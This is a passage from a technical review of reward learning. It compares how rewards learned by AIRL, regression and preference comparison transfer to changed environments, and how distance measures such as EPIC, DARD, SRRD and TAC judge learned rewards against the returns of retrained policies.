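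In the maze, the agent had to pass the wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old route, which the wall now blocked. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one, and the GAIL policy scored −29.9.

In the second test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Under a new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. It did not move forwards with the state-action AIRL reward, with GAN-GCL (−44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one) or with the GAIL policy (−58.8). Training with the same algorithm on the ground-truth reward gave 315.5, so the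 state-only AIRL reward achieved about 41 per cent of that score.

AIRL and GAN-GCL also used different types of model. AIRL's reward g was a linear function of its inputs, while GAN-GCL and GAIL used neural networks with 32 units per layer. Some of AIRL's advantage may come from this difference, because a linear reward can't form a false peak in the middle of an unfamiliar region.

A later paper, *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), also gives results for the modified ant, but its figures for AIRL, GAIL and the ground truth are probably copied from Fu and colleagues, not independently measured. Its scores of 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the ground truth match the originals to the decimal, and its score for GAIL, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze. The new results are for f-IRL, which adjusts a state-only reward until the agent visits states as often as the expert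 does, and for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that AIRL approximates. They scored 141.1 and 145.5, also less than half the ground-truth figure.

Some researchers have tried to make state-action rewards transfer. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the action as an input and bases its shaping term on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its next state. Zhang and colleagues cite its experiments as evidence of transfer to changed structures and dynamics. The corridor example still applies to such a model, because its form allows it to reward pressing a button.

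### Why a later study found the opposite

Gleave and colleagues' state-only AIRL reward failed in a very similar maze. It also failed in the *training* maze, where the wall had not moved. A reward that explains the expert's behaviour makes that behaviour optimal in the environment where the expert acted, even if the reward transfers badly. Violations of decomposability or determinism could explain a failure in the test maze alone, but not a failure in the training maze. The reward must have been wrong, or very hard to optimise, in the maze where AIRL learned it.

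Fu and colleagues describe a likely cause in their appendix. As training goes on, the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, so the final reward fits the current policy's behaviour and is hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this effect, they trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. Gleave and colleagues proposed the same effect as the reason for their result, and it would be stronger in an AIRL implementation that doesn't store old samples.

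Ni and colleagues tested retraining in the original environment, with one demonstration and three seeds. On HalfCheetah, a new policy trained on the AIRL reward got −0.03 times the expert's return. The figure was 0.96 for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and 1.02 for f-IRL, so demonstrations can yield a reward that trains a new policy. The AIRL result is weak evidence about forgetting, however, because their version of AIRL had failed before retraining began, with its co-trained policy reaching only 0.19. On the other three robots, AIRL scored almost zero even after extensive tuning, and Ni and colleagues did not test the rewards it learned there.

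That version used soft actor-critic (SAC), a policy-training algorithm that adds its own bonus for varied actions, in place of TRPO. SAC alone does not explain the failure, because Zhang and colleagues also combined AIRL with SAC, and their co-trained policies came close to the expert on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three of the same four robots. They updated the policy several times for each update of the classifier and had a million recorded expert steps, whereas Ni and colleagues had at most 16 expert trajectories. Such different results suggest that AIRL training is fragile, which also fits the large differences between the two versions of Gleave and colleagues' paper.

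Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer by learning rewards with SAC and with PPO, freezing them, and using each algorithm to train new policies on them. They tried three transfers between mazes and two from the ordinary ant to altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. SAC gave better imitation, but the rewards learned with it transferred poorly. The rewards learned with PPO transferred well when SAC trained the new policies, with returns close to those from the ground-truth reward.

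The proposed explanation for this is a derivation in which the SAC reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's action probabilities, and so on the training environment. The derivation assumes that neither the expert nor PPO gets a bonus for varied actions. But AIRL's training signal, f − log π(a|s), already contains such a bonus, whichever algorithm maximises it. A better explanation may be that SAC adds the bonus a second time. The experimental result does not depend on the derivation.

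The transfer most like Gleave and colleagues' was between two mazes that differ in which side is open. There, the PPO rewards also did well when PPO trained the new policies, so retraining with PPO cannot be the whole reason for the later failure. Zhang and colleagues also took the reward at six points late in AIRL training, and new policies did well with all six, which is evidence against rapid forgetting, at least in their implementation. However, the five seeds at each point vary the new policies, not the reward learning.

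AIRL can therefore learn a transferable reward in this kind of maze, but it does not do so reliably. The best-supported reasons are forgetting and unstable training. The form of the reward model may also matter, because Gleave and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, while Fu and colleagues used a linear function. None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time in the same maze.

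### Demonstrations in several environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can distinguish between rewards that fit the first equally well. If an expert demonstrates the corridor task twice, it presses right with normal controls and left with reversed controls. The reward for pressing "right" fits only the first demonstration, while the reward for being at G fits both. This works even if the reward model can depend on actions.

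Earlier theoretical work had shown that two experts with the same reward are enough for a learned reward to transfer if their dynamics differ in the right way and the learner knows their policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same condition on the dynamics doesn't guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations.

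The slippery floor described earlier illustrates why. The expert's behaviour there reveals only the weighted average of x, the reward for reaching B, and y, the reward for slipping: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0. A second floor with a slip probability of 0.4 adds the equation 0.6x + 0.4y = −1, and the only solution to both equations is x = 1, y = −4.

A second floor with a slip probability of 0.21 also determines x and y in principle, since 0.79x + 0.21y = −0.05. But if sampling error changes −0.05 to 0, the solution becomes x = y = 0 and the penalty for slipping disappears. The same error on the more slippery floor changes the solution only to x = 0.95 and y = −3.8. The environments must therefore differ enough for the difference to be detectable from a finite number of demonstrations.

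Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments the expert demonstrates in. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst regret across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If the optimal policy for an environment outside the set depends on some part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, there is a further error that no amount of data removes. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's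 choices are.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which it collected 100 demonstrations. The environments came in "uniform" sets, where rewards transferred poorly between every pair, and "mixed" sets, where some pairs were much more alike than others. They calculated the worst regret over 1,000 new environments, averaged over 20 runs. This regret includes the expert's bonus for varied actions.

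| Method | Worst regret × 100, uniform set | Worst regret × 100, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, earlier method of choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
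| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| One policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the uniform sets, most of the gain comes from using several environments instead of one, which cuts the regret from 18.18 to 3.15. Active choice reduces it only a little more. In the mixed sets, taking the environments in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates, and active choice reduces the regret by about a third.

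Villin and colleagues found that a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert's actions in that environment. Researchers often justify inverse reinforcement learning by arguing that rewards transfer better than policies, but in this experiment that was true only with demonstrations from several environments. The reward could depend on actions, so the result does not apply to a state-only reward. The experiment did not test AIRL.

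They also ran the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without the warm-up, actively choosing mazes matched with 20 demonstrations the result of going through the mazes in turn with 100. The method often chose mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward. All these environments are small enough to solve exactly, and the method has not been tested on a task like the ant.

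The same problem arises when another player determines what an action achieves. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, such as rangers who plan patrols against poachers. They prove that in some games, no amount of watching the follower respond to one fixed strategy reveals enough about its reward to plan a good new strategy. Their remedy is also to vary the conditions on purpose.

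### Transfer of regression and preference rewards

Reward labels remove the ambiguity that shaping causes, but a regression model can still attach reward to an action rather than its result. In the four-square maze, the ground-truth reward is 1 for moving into G, and during training the agent can do this only by moving east from B. A state-action model trained on perfect labels therefore learns to give a reward of 1 for taking the east action at B. If someone then swaps the effects of east and west, that action takes the agent back to A, but the model still gives it a reward of 1. The best policy for this learned reward moves back and forth between A and B and never reaches G.

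Adding the next state as an input allows a model to generalise correctly but does not ensure that it will, because the combination of B, "west" and G never occurred in training. A model that takes only the next state must assign the reward to arriving at G, because its output cannot depend on the previous state or the action.

Preference comparison has the same weakness. If the judge compares whole episodes, the data also don't determine some of the potential-based shaping in the reward, and a reward model that takes states and actions as input can represent that shaping as rewards for particular actions.

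When the number of comparisons is limited, even more rewards fit them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods, whether they learn from demonstrations or comparisons, pick an arbitrary reward from all those that fit the data. They propose choosing the policy whose worst-case regret over that set is smallest. In the reversed corridor, if the set contains both the goal reward and the button reward, no policy does well under both. The worst-case regret therefore stays large, and the user can infer that the data do not determine what to do there. Their algorithm solves a narrower problem, estimating how much better one policy is than another, so using this approach for transfer is still a proposal.

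There is less experimental evidence on transfer for regression and preference comparison than for learning from demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues tested one reward learned by regression and one learned from preferences in a new maze, and both produced good policies. Moving a wall changes the route but not what the actions do in open space, so this was a mild test for a reward that already closely matched the true one. Fu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues ran experiments on altered ants and random dynamics, but all used rewards learned from demonstrations.

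## When reward distance and policy return disagree

A learned reward's distance from the truth can conflict with the return of a policy trained on it for two reasons already described: training can fail on a good reward, and narrow coverage can hide the fault in a bad one, as it did with Mirage. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found a third reason in the EPIC calculation itself. To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward over jumps from each state to states drawn from the whole data set. Many of these jumps cannot happen; the paper's example is a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward usually has a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network's training data do nothing to constrain the value it outputs.

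### An impossible jump

A corridor with six squares has a wall at each end, and the agent moves one square left or right at every step.

```
1  2  3  4  5  6
```

The ground-truth reward is 1 for a move that ends in square 6, including when the agent bumps into the wall there, and 0 for any other move. A learned reward matches it everywhere except on the jump from square 1 to square 6, where it gives 13 instead of 1. No agent can make that jump, so every policy has the same return under both rewards.

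There are 36 ordered pairs of squares, but only 12 are possible moves. If EPIC weights all squares equally, it averages over all 36 pairs, so the false value raises the average reward for leaving square 1 by 12/6 = 2. Canonicalisation then lowers the reward for 1→2 by 2 and, with γ = 0.9, raises the reward for 2→1 by 1.8. The resulting EPIC distance over the 12 possible moves is 0.53. Unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, so this distance makes a reward that is perfect for this corridor look poor.

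### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues' remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's structure but averages over different states. For each of the two reward functions being compared, both methods start from R(s, a, s′), add the first term in the table and subtract the other two. They then take the Pearson distance between the two results.

| Term | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving s′ | γE[R(s′, A, S′)], with S′ any state in the data | γE[R(s′, A, S″)], with S″ a state that can follow s′ |
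| Leaving s | E[R(s, A, S′)], with S′ any state in the data | E[R(s, A, S′)], with S′ a state that can follow s |
| Last term | γE[R(S, A, S′)], with S and S′ any two states | γE[R(S′, A, S″)], with the S′ and S″ of the two rows above |

A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, supplies S′ and S″. The first two averages therefore include only transitions the agent could make, provided the model is right.

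The last term is a compromise. The first two averages cancel the potentials of s and s′, but shaping still leaves γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(S′), which subtracting γR(S′, A, S″) removes exactly. However, S″ follows s′, not S′, so the step from S′ to S″ may be impossible. For the move 2→3 in the corridor, S′ can be 1 and S″ can be 4, a jump of three squares. DARD uses no longer jump here, so it never uses the false value for 1→6, and the distance between the two rewards is 0. An error in the reward for the jump from 1 to 4 would still affect the distance.

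### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal among randomly moving balls and gets a positive ground-truth reward when it is close enough to the goal. In Reacher, a jointed arm is rewarded for touching a target and penalized for its distance from the target and for large actions.

They tested five rewards besides the ground truth:

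- *Shaped*: the ground truth plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- *Feasibility*: the shaped reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones.
- *Regression*: a network fitted to the shaped reward on recorded transitions.
- *Shuffled regression*: the same, but trained on states paired at random with actions and next states from elsewhere in the data, which is how EPIC combines them.
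- *Preference comparison*: a network fitted to comparisons of segments, labelled by their ground-truth return.

The study does not include an AIRL reward. All policies were trained with PPO. Each figure in the table is a mean over five runs. Each run repeated the whole procedure, from data collection through reward learning to evaluation, so unlike the earlier maze results, the means do not depend on a single learned reward. Distances are multiplied by 1,000 and were computed first with a coverage distribution from random actions, then with one from an expert.

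| Task and reward | DARD, random / expert | EPIC, random / expert | Return of retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, ground truth | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.61 |
| Bouncing Balls, shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, feasibility | 0 / 0 | 642 / 601 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, shuffled regression | 12.3 / 9.63 | 14.4 / 6.20 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 28.4 / 12.7 | 690 / 613 | 12.0 |
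| Bouncing Balls, preference comparison | 110 / 60.0 | 697 / 650 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, ground truth | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher, shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 78.4 |
| Reacher, feasibility | 0 / 0 | 529 / 221 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, shuffled regression | 30.9 / 130 | 27.3 / 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 49.7 / 184 | 182 / 175 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preference comparison | 63.5 / 251 | 165 / 170 | 32.8 |

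The two regression rewards give the clearest evidence that impossible transitions cause the disagreement. They share a method, a network and a target, and differ only in the transitions they were trained on. In Bouncing Balls under random actions, training on shuffled transitions cuts the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014, while the return stays about the same. However, this training requires labels for events that cannot happen, such as a robot teleporting. A synthetic oracle can calculate these labels, but a person would struggle to provide them.

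Bouncing Balls somewhat exaggerates the fault, because Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs that would make the networks vulnerable to impossible jumps. One was the squared distance between positions in s and s′. But in Reacher the networks received the plain state, action and next state, and the EPIC distance for regression under random actions was still nearly seven times as large as for shuffled regression.

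Distance and return also conflict most sharply in Reacher. New policies trained on the regression reward scored 82.3, about the same as those trained on the ground truth, while those trained on the preference reward scored 32.8. Yet under random actions, the preference reward had the smaller EPIC distance from the ground truth, at 0.165 against 0.182. With standard errors of 0.004 and 0.011, this reversal could be chance, as could the even smaller one under expert coverage. The data do show that EPIC could not distinguish a reward that trained good policies from one that did not.

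DARD ranked the two rewards correctly under both coverage distributions, by margins of more than three standard errors. Under random actions, however, its distances were 0.050 and 0.064, which correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992. A reader who saw only those numbers would not expect one reward to yield 40 per cent of the other's return. No distance threshold carries over between tasks either, because the preference reward in Bouncing Balls was further from the ground truth, at 0.110, yet its policies did better than those trained on the ground truth.

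The conflict in Bouncing Balls comes from policy training. The ground-truth reward has distance 0 by definition, but it produced the lowest return in its group because PPO learned faster or further with shaping. The regression labels included that shaping, while the preference labels came from unshaped returns, so the gaps between the two methods in this study are partly due to their different labels.

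A further test used 128 random mixtures of Reacher's three reward components. Mixtures with small DARD distances generally produced high returns, but much of this pattern reflected whether the mixture rewarded or penalised reaching the target. Some mixtures close to the true reward trained poor policies because they gave little guidance on the way to the target. Other mixtures trained good policies despite being far from the true reward under random actions. These mixtures hardly penalised large actions, so the arm swung quickly to the target, incurred a penalty for the first few steps and then stayed almost still.

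### The price of DARD

DARD needs a transition model, which has to be learned when no simulator is available. Using learned models barely changed the distances in Bouncing Balls, but in Reacher under expert coverage they fell from 0.184 to 0.143 for regression and from 0.251 to 0.210 for preference comparison. Wulfe and colleagues traced this drop to the learned model overestimating movements near the target. The arm positions it predicted were often clearly outside the target zone, where rewards are easier to predict, so the learned rewards looked better than they were.

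A wrong transition model can't make equivalent rewards look different, since the shaping cancels out whatever states the model supplies, but it can make different rewards look alike. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions may then have a DARD distance of 0, unless the coverage distribution contains a collision.

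DARD also works badly when all moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, as in PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues compared all three learning methods. Wulfe and colleagues fitted a regression reward in PointMaze, then repeated the test with time steps five times as long. Distances are again multiplied by 1,000.

| Time step | DARD, random / expert | EPIC, random / expert | Return, ground truth | Return, regression |
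|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 195 / 480 | 14.8 / 34.2 | −4.73 | −8.02 |
| Five times longer | 16.3 / 47.5 | 6.34 / 25.4 | −2.10 | −2.59 |

DARD compares each move with its neighbours. Suppose the choice of move changes the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the learned reward adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.005. Once the local average is subtracted from each reward, their correlation is 0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.89, which gives a distance of 0.23. If longer steps raise the true reward's standard deviation to 0.05 and the errors stay the same, the correlation rises to 0.995 and the distance falls to 0.05. EPIC compares moves across the whole maze, where the true reward varies far more than it does between neighbouring moves.

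The regression policies scored somewhat worse than those trained on the true reward, so EPIC's distance of 0.015 may be too low. (Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the returns in the earlier study.) But 0.480 seems too high. It is larger than the EPIC distance of 0.404 for a state-only AIRL reward whose policies scored −27.3, and a return of −8.02 does not suggest a reward that bad.

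PointMaze also favors EPIC because the ground-truth reward depends only on the current state and action. A learned model therefore tends to ignore the next state, so impossible next states have little effect on EPIC's distance. This helps explain why the original experiments did not reveal the fault.

### Whether impossible transitions should count

A change to the environment can make previously impossible transitions possible. Suppose someone digs a tunnel in the corridor, so that pressing left in square 1 takes the agent to square 6. An agent trained on the true reward stays at 6 and, starting there, gets a return of 10. An agent trained on the learned reward leaves 6, walks back to 1 and takes the tunnel for its reward of 13, repeatedly. Its return is about 16.4 under the learned reward but only about 1.3 under the true reward. EPIC's distance of 0.53 wrongly suggested a problem in the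 original corridor but correctly suggested one in the corridor with the tunnel. DARD's distance of 0 was correct only without the tunnel.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for this situation. Wulfe and colleagues concede that, without further information about the environment, one could justifiably regard two rewards as different even if they differ only on impossible transitions. But they object that, in practice, a learned reward's values on such transitions are unreliable, and that in many physical settings the dynamics will hardly change.

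In the tunnel example, each side seems to be right about a different kind of change. EPIC spreads an error on one impossible jump over every move into or out of the square where the jump starts, and gives the same weight to a jump that could become possible as to one that never will. An experimenter who expects a particular change can get a more specific answer by running DARD with a transition model of the changed environment and coverage data that include the new moves. For unforeseen changes, a large EPIC distance is still a warning, but a weak one for learned rewards, because rewards that train excellent policies can also have large EPIC distances.

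Possible but rare transitions can cause a related mismatch. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on the data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret.

The faulty reward in the four-square maze, which gives 0.12 for bumping into the wall at C, illustrates both results. The average absolute error is 0.0012 if these bumps make up 1 per cent of the data and 0.000012 if they make up one transition in 10,000, but the regret is 0.9 in both cases. At 1 per cent, an average error below about 0.0011 would require the reward for a bump to be below 0.111, which is too low to make staying at C worthwhile. How low the error must be therefore depends on how often the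 data contain the transitions that a new policy will exploit. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy.

### Distances for sparse data

When rewards are known only for recorded transitions, the averages that EPIC and DARD compute are missing terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect on EPIC in a world of eight states where the unshaped reward is always 1. They added random shaping with potentials of up to 20 and computed the canonicalised reward of one transition, which should be 0 whatever the shaping. It was 0 in all 1,000 simulations when every transition was recorded. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing. The calculation still divided the sum of the recorded rewards by the full number of states, so the averages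 no longer cancelled the potentials.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), builds its averages from moves that start and end where the recorded ones do. Its first four terms resemble DARD's, except that the last of them averages over the whole sample instead of the neighbourhood of s and s′. These four terms alone do not cancel the shaping, so SRRD adds four more:

γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)].

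S₁ are the states that follow s′, and S₂ are those that follow s. S₃ are all the starting states of recorded transitions, and S₄ are their successors. S₅ and S₆ are the successors of S₁ and S₂, respectively. The last two terms can still need transitions that are missing from the sample, but some of those they need are always likely to be in it.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that survives when data are missing, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. SRRD's limit is lower than DARD's only because the measure also divides by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the other two. Without dividing by reward size or number of terms, the limit is 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD, and 4M for EPIC.

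The case for SRRD over DARD therefore rests on experiments. In 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues used sparse samples to compare a reward with a shaped copy of it. SRRD came closest to the correct distance of 0. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, which kept coverage below 10 per cent, EPIC did little better than a plain correlation. A measure that gave every pair of rewards a small distance would also do well on this test alone.

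A second experiment guards against that by using the distances to identify which of several agents a reward came from. Across seven domains with four kinds of reward each, including AIRL rewards, SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. In Bouncing Balls, SRRD identified the agent from its AIRL reward 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for DARD and 46.1 per cent for EPIC. In StarCraft II, DARD was slightly ahead of SRRD, at 78.1 per cent against 77.0. However, a distance can identify agents well without predicting which reward will train a better policy.

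### Ranking trajectories

Another group of measures dispenses with both the canonicalisation and the ground-truth reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, asks only whether a reward ranks recorded behaviour as a person does:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

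In their example, a car that drives safely has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks that driver above the parked car. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five of the six pairs, which gives TAC = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Potential shaping leaves TAC unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states, a condition that also limits the correlation of episode returns. TAC also depends heavily on which trajectories people rank. In the four-square maze, the faulty reward correctly ranks the direct path above the detour, so it scores 1 on that pair. Adding one trajectory that enters C and bumps into the wall forever creates two pairs that the reward ranks wrongly, and TAC drops to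 −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend sampling qualitatively different behaviour. In a small grid world, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

A ranking measure can disagree with policy return even when both are computed perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two rewards with the same optimal policies may still order the other policies differently. Retraining a policy to the optimum does not reveal this difference, but TAC can fall well below 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) chooses TAC over retraining partly because retraining examines only the behaviour that a reward ranks highest. Its stated aim is aligned rewards rather than rewards that can train policies. Conversely, a sparse reward and its shaped version rank trajectories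 with a common start identically, but in Bouncing Balls they trained policies with returns of 9.61 and 12.0.

There is some evidence that TAC helps people find rewards that train good policies. In the first study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners compared pairs of hand-written rewards and picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without TAC and 93 per cent with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the practitioner had seen TAC scores and in 20 per cent otherwise. With five or six people in each group, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

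The 2026 paper also turns TAC into a training loss for preference comparison. It replaces the count of correctly ranked pairs with

1 − E[y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))],

where G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the judge prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference. The loss for one pair can never exceed 2, while the usual cross-entropy grows without limit as a prediction gets more confidently wrong, so a mislabelled pair has less influence. Reward models trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with cross-entropy in Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper. The choice of loss can thus change the result within what this comparison treats as one method.

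In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of two trajectories are too coarse to tell a good reward from a moderately good one. Their measure, PPAC, starts with a policy that imitates the rejected trajectories and improves it step by step towards the preferred ones. This produces a series of policies whose order of quality is known. PPAC is the rank correlation between this order and the order of the policies' returns under the reward being judged.

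The test used five hand-written rewards in a grid task with a key and a door: the ground truth, a shaped version, one with a small bonus for a distracting second goal, one with a large bonus for that goal, and a constant. PPAC gave them 0.98, 0.98, 0.64, 0.48 and −0.94, in that order. TAC gave 1 to the first four and −1 to the constant. But the trajectories came from only two policies, an expert and a half-trained one, so any reward that ranked the expert higher scored 1 on TAC. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a much more varied sample.

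The STARC distance did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests than it should in theory. The shaped reward should be at distance 0 from the true reward, but its measured distance was 1.32 in the grid task and 0.67 on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah reward with the small distracting bonus was closer, at 0.25. Estimation errors of this kind had already appeared in Skalse and colleagues' own Reacher results.

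PPAC's guarantee of steady improvement holds only if the preferred trajectories are optimal and the estimate of the expert's values is accurate. A small set of comparisons may not provide such an estimate. Wang and colleagues add that a high score is evidence of a good reward only within the coverage of the trajectories supplied.

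## Unequal data and supervision between the methods

Experimenters can rank learned rewards by distance or return, but neither measure shows whether a method did well because it learns better or because it had more to learn from. They cannot simply give all three methods the same data, because regression learns from labels, preference comparison from comparisons, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations.

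### What to hold equal

The same number of *samples*, counted here as transitions, can take different amounts of *labelling effort*. Suppose three people each supply data covering ten transitions in the four-square maze. One labels every transition with its reward, which takes ten judgments. Another watches two five-step segments and picks the better one, which takes one judgment. The third steers the agent for ten steps, which takes ten choices and some skill.

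The amount of *information* also differs. A comparison without ties provides at most one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A choice among four moves can provide two bits, and a rating from 1 to 10 about 3.3. The *coverage* differs too, because people can label or compare behaviour of any quality, whereas an expert demonstrates only good behaviour. Finally, an experimenter can spend more time *tuning* one method than another.

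Equalising one of these quantities usually unbalances another. A judge has to answer at least four comparisons, and watch up to eight segments instead of one, to provide as many bits as a single rating. Someone who pays labellers will want to compare the methods at equal effort, but someone who wants to know which training procedure is better should hold coverage and tuning equal.

### An audit of the PointMaze study

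Gleave and colleagues equalised none of these five quantities when they applied all three methods in PointMaze. Their appendix gives these details:

| | Regression | Preference comparison | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 million labelled transitions | 5 million steps in five-step segments | 100,000 steps of expert behaviour |
| Source of the behaviour | Fresh samples from a coverage distribution | Fresh samples from a coverage distribution | The expert, plus 1 million steps by the co-trained policy |
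| Settings tuned | Batch size, learning rate, training length | Batch size, learning rate, segment length | None (library defaults, but longer training) |
| Training runs | No repeats mentioned | No repeats mentioned | Best of five |

Five million steps make a million segments, or about 500,000 comparisons if the total counts both segments of each pair.

Regression received the most data and AIRL the least, with a 100-fold difference between them. This probably explains little of AIRL's failure, because the policies it trained alongside its rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so the demonstrations were sufficient for imitation. More steps from the same expert would mostly have repeated the same route. On HalfCheetah, Ni and colleagues learned good rewards from a single demonstration using two other inverse reinforcement learning methods.

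Regression may have had far more labels than it needed. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units has 1,121 weights, plus 32 for every input, so there were thousands of exact labels per weight. Gleave and colleagues do not make clear how few would have been enough. They write in the main text that the regression and preference rewards converged quickly to low distance and low regret, but in the appendix that regression converged slowly and needed its 10 million steps. Both can be true if "quickly" means compared with AIRL.

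Counting only the 100,000 expert steps also understates the supervision that went into the demonstrations. Training the nine candidate experts for a million steps each used about 9 million true rewards, nearly as many as regression received directly. The equivalent for human experts is the time they spent learning the skill.

*Coverage* is a more serious inequality, and it favours regression and preference comparison on every measure. Their training batches came from a coverage distribution of the kind on which Gleave and colleagues later measured the EPIC distance, though the appendix does not specify which of the three ordinary distributions was used. At least one distance was therefore measured on behaviour similar to their training data. If that data included random moves, the reward models had also been trained on the clumsy behaviour with which every retrained policy starts. AIRL's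 classifier was trained on such behaviour only in the early rounds.

Part of this advantage is inherent to the type of data, because expert demonstrations cannot show poor behavior. But preference comparison had better coverage here than it usually does, when the segments come from a policy trained alongside the reward model.

Gleave and colleagues do not report two runs that would have helped separate the effect of data coverage from the effect of the method. The first would fit regression to true labels on only the 100,000 expert steps. If policies retrained on that reward also failed, narrow data would be enough to explain the failure. The second would give AIRL's classifier a fixed share of random behaviour in every round.

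*Tuning* also favours regression and preference comparison. The advantage may be small for regression, since many combinations of batch size and learning rate worked well. Tuning may have mattered more for preference comparison, where the sweep included segment length. AIRL was tuned the least, though it probably had the most to gain, given how widely its results vary between studies.

Keeping the best of five runs is the only inequality that favours AIRL. Suppose each AIRL run has probability p of producing a reward that can train a new policy. If the researchers chose the best run by the return of retrained policies, all five runs must have failed, which has probability (1 − p)⁵. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds 0.45, so the result would be fair evidence that AIRL fails more often than not with these settings. If they chose it by the return of the co-trained policy, they may have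 retrained on only one of the five rewards, and one failure would not be surprising even if p were 0.8.

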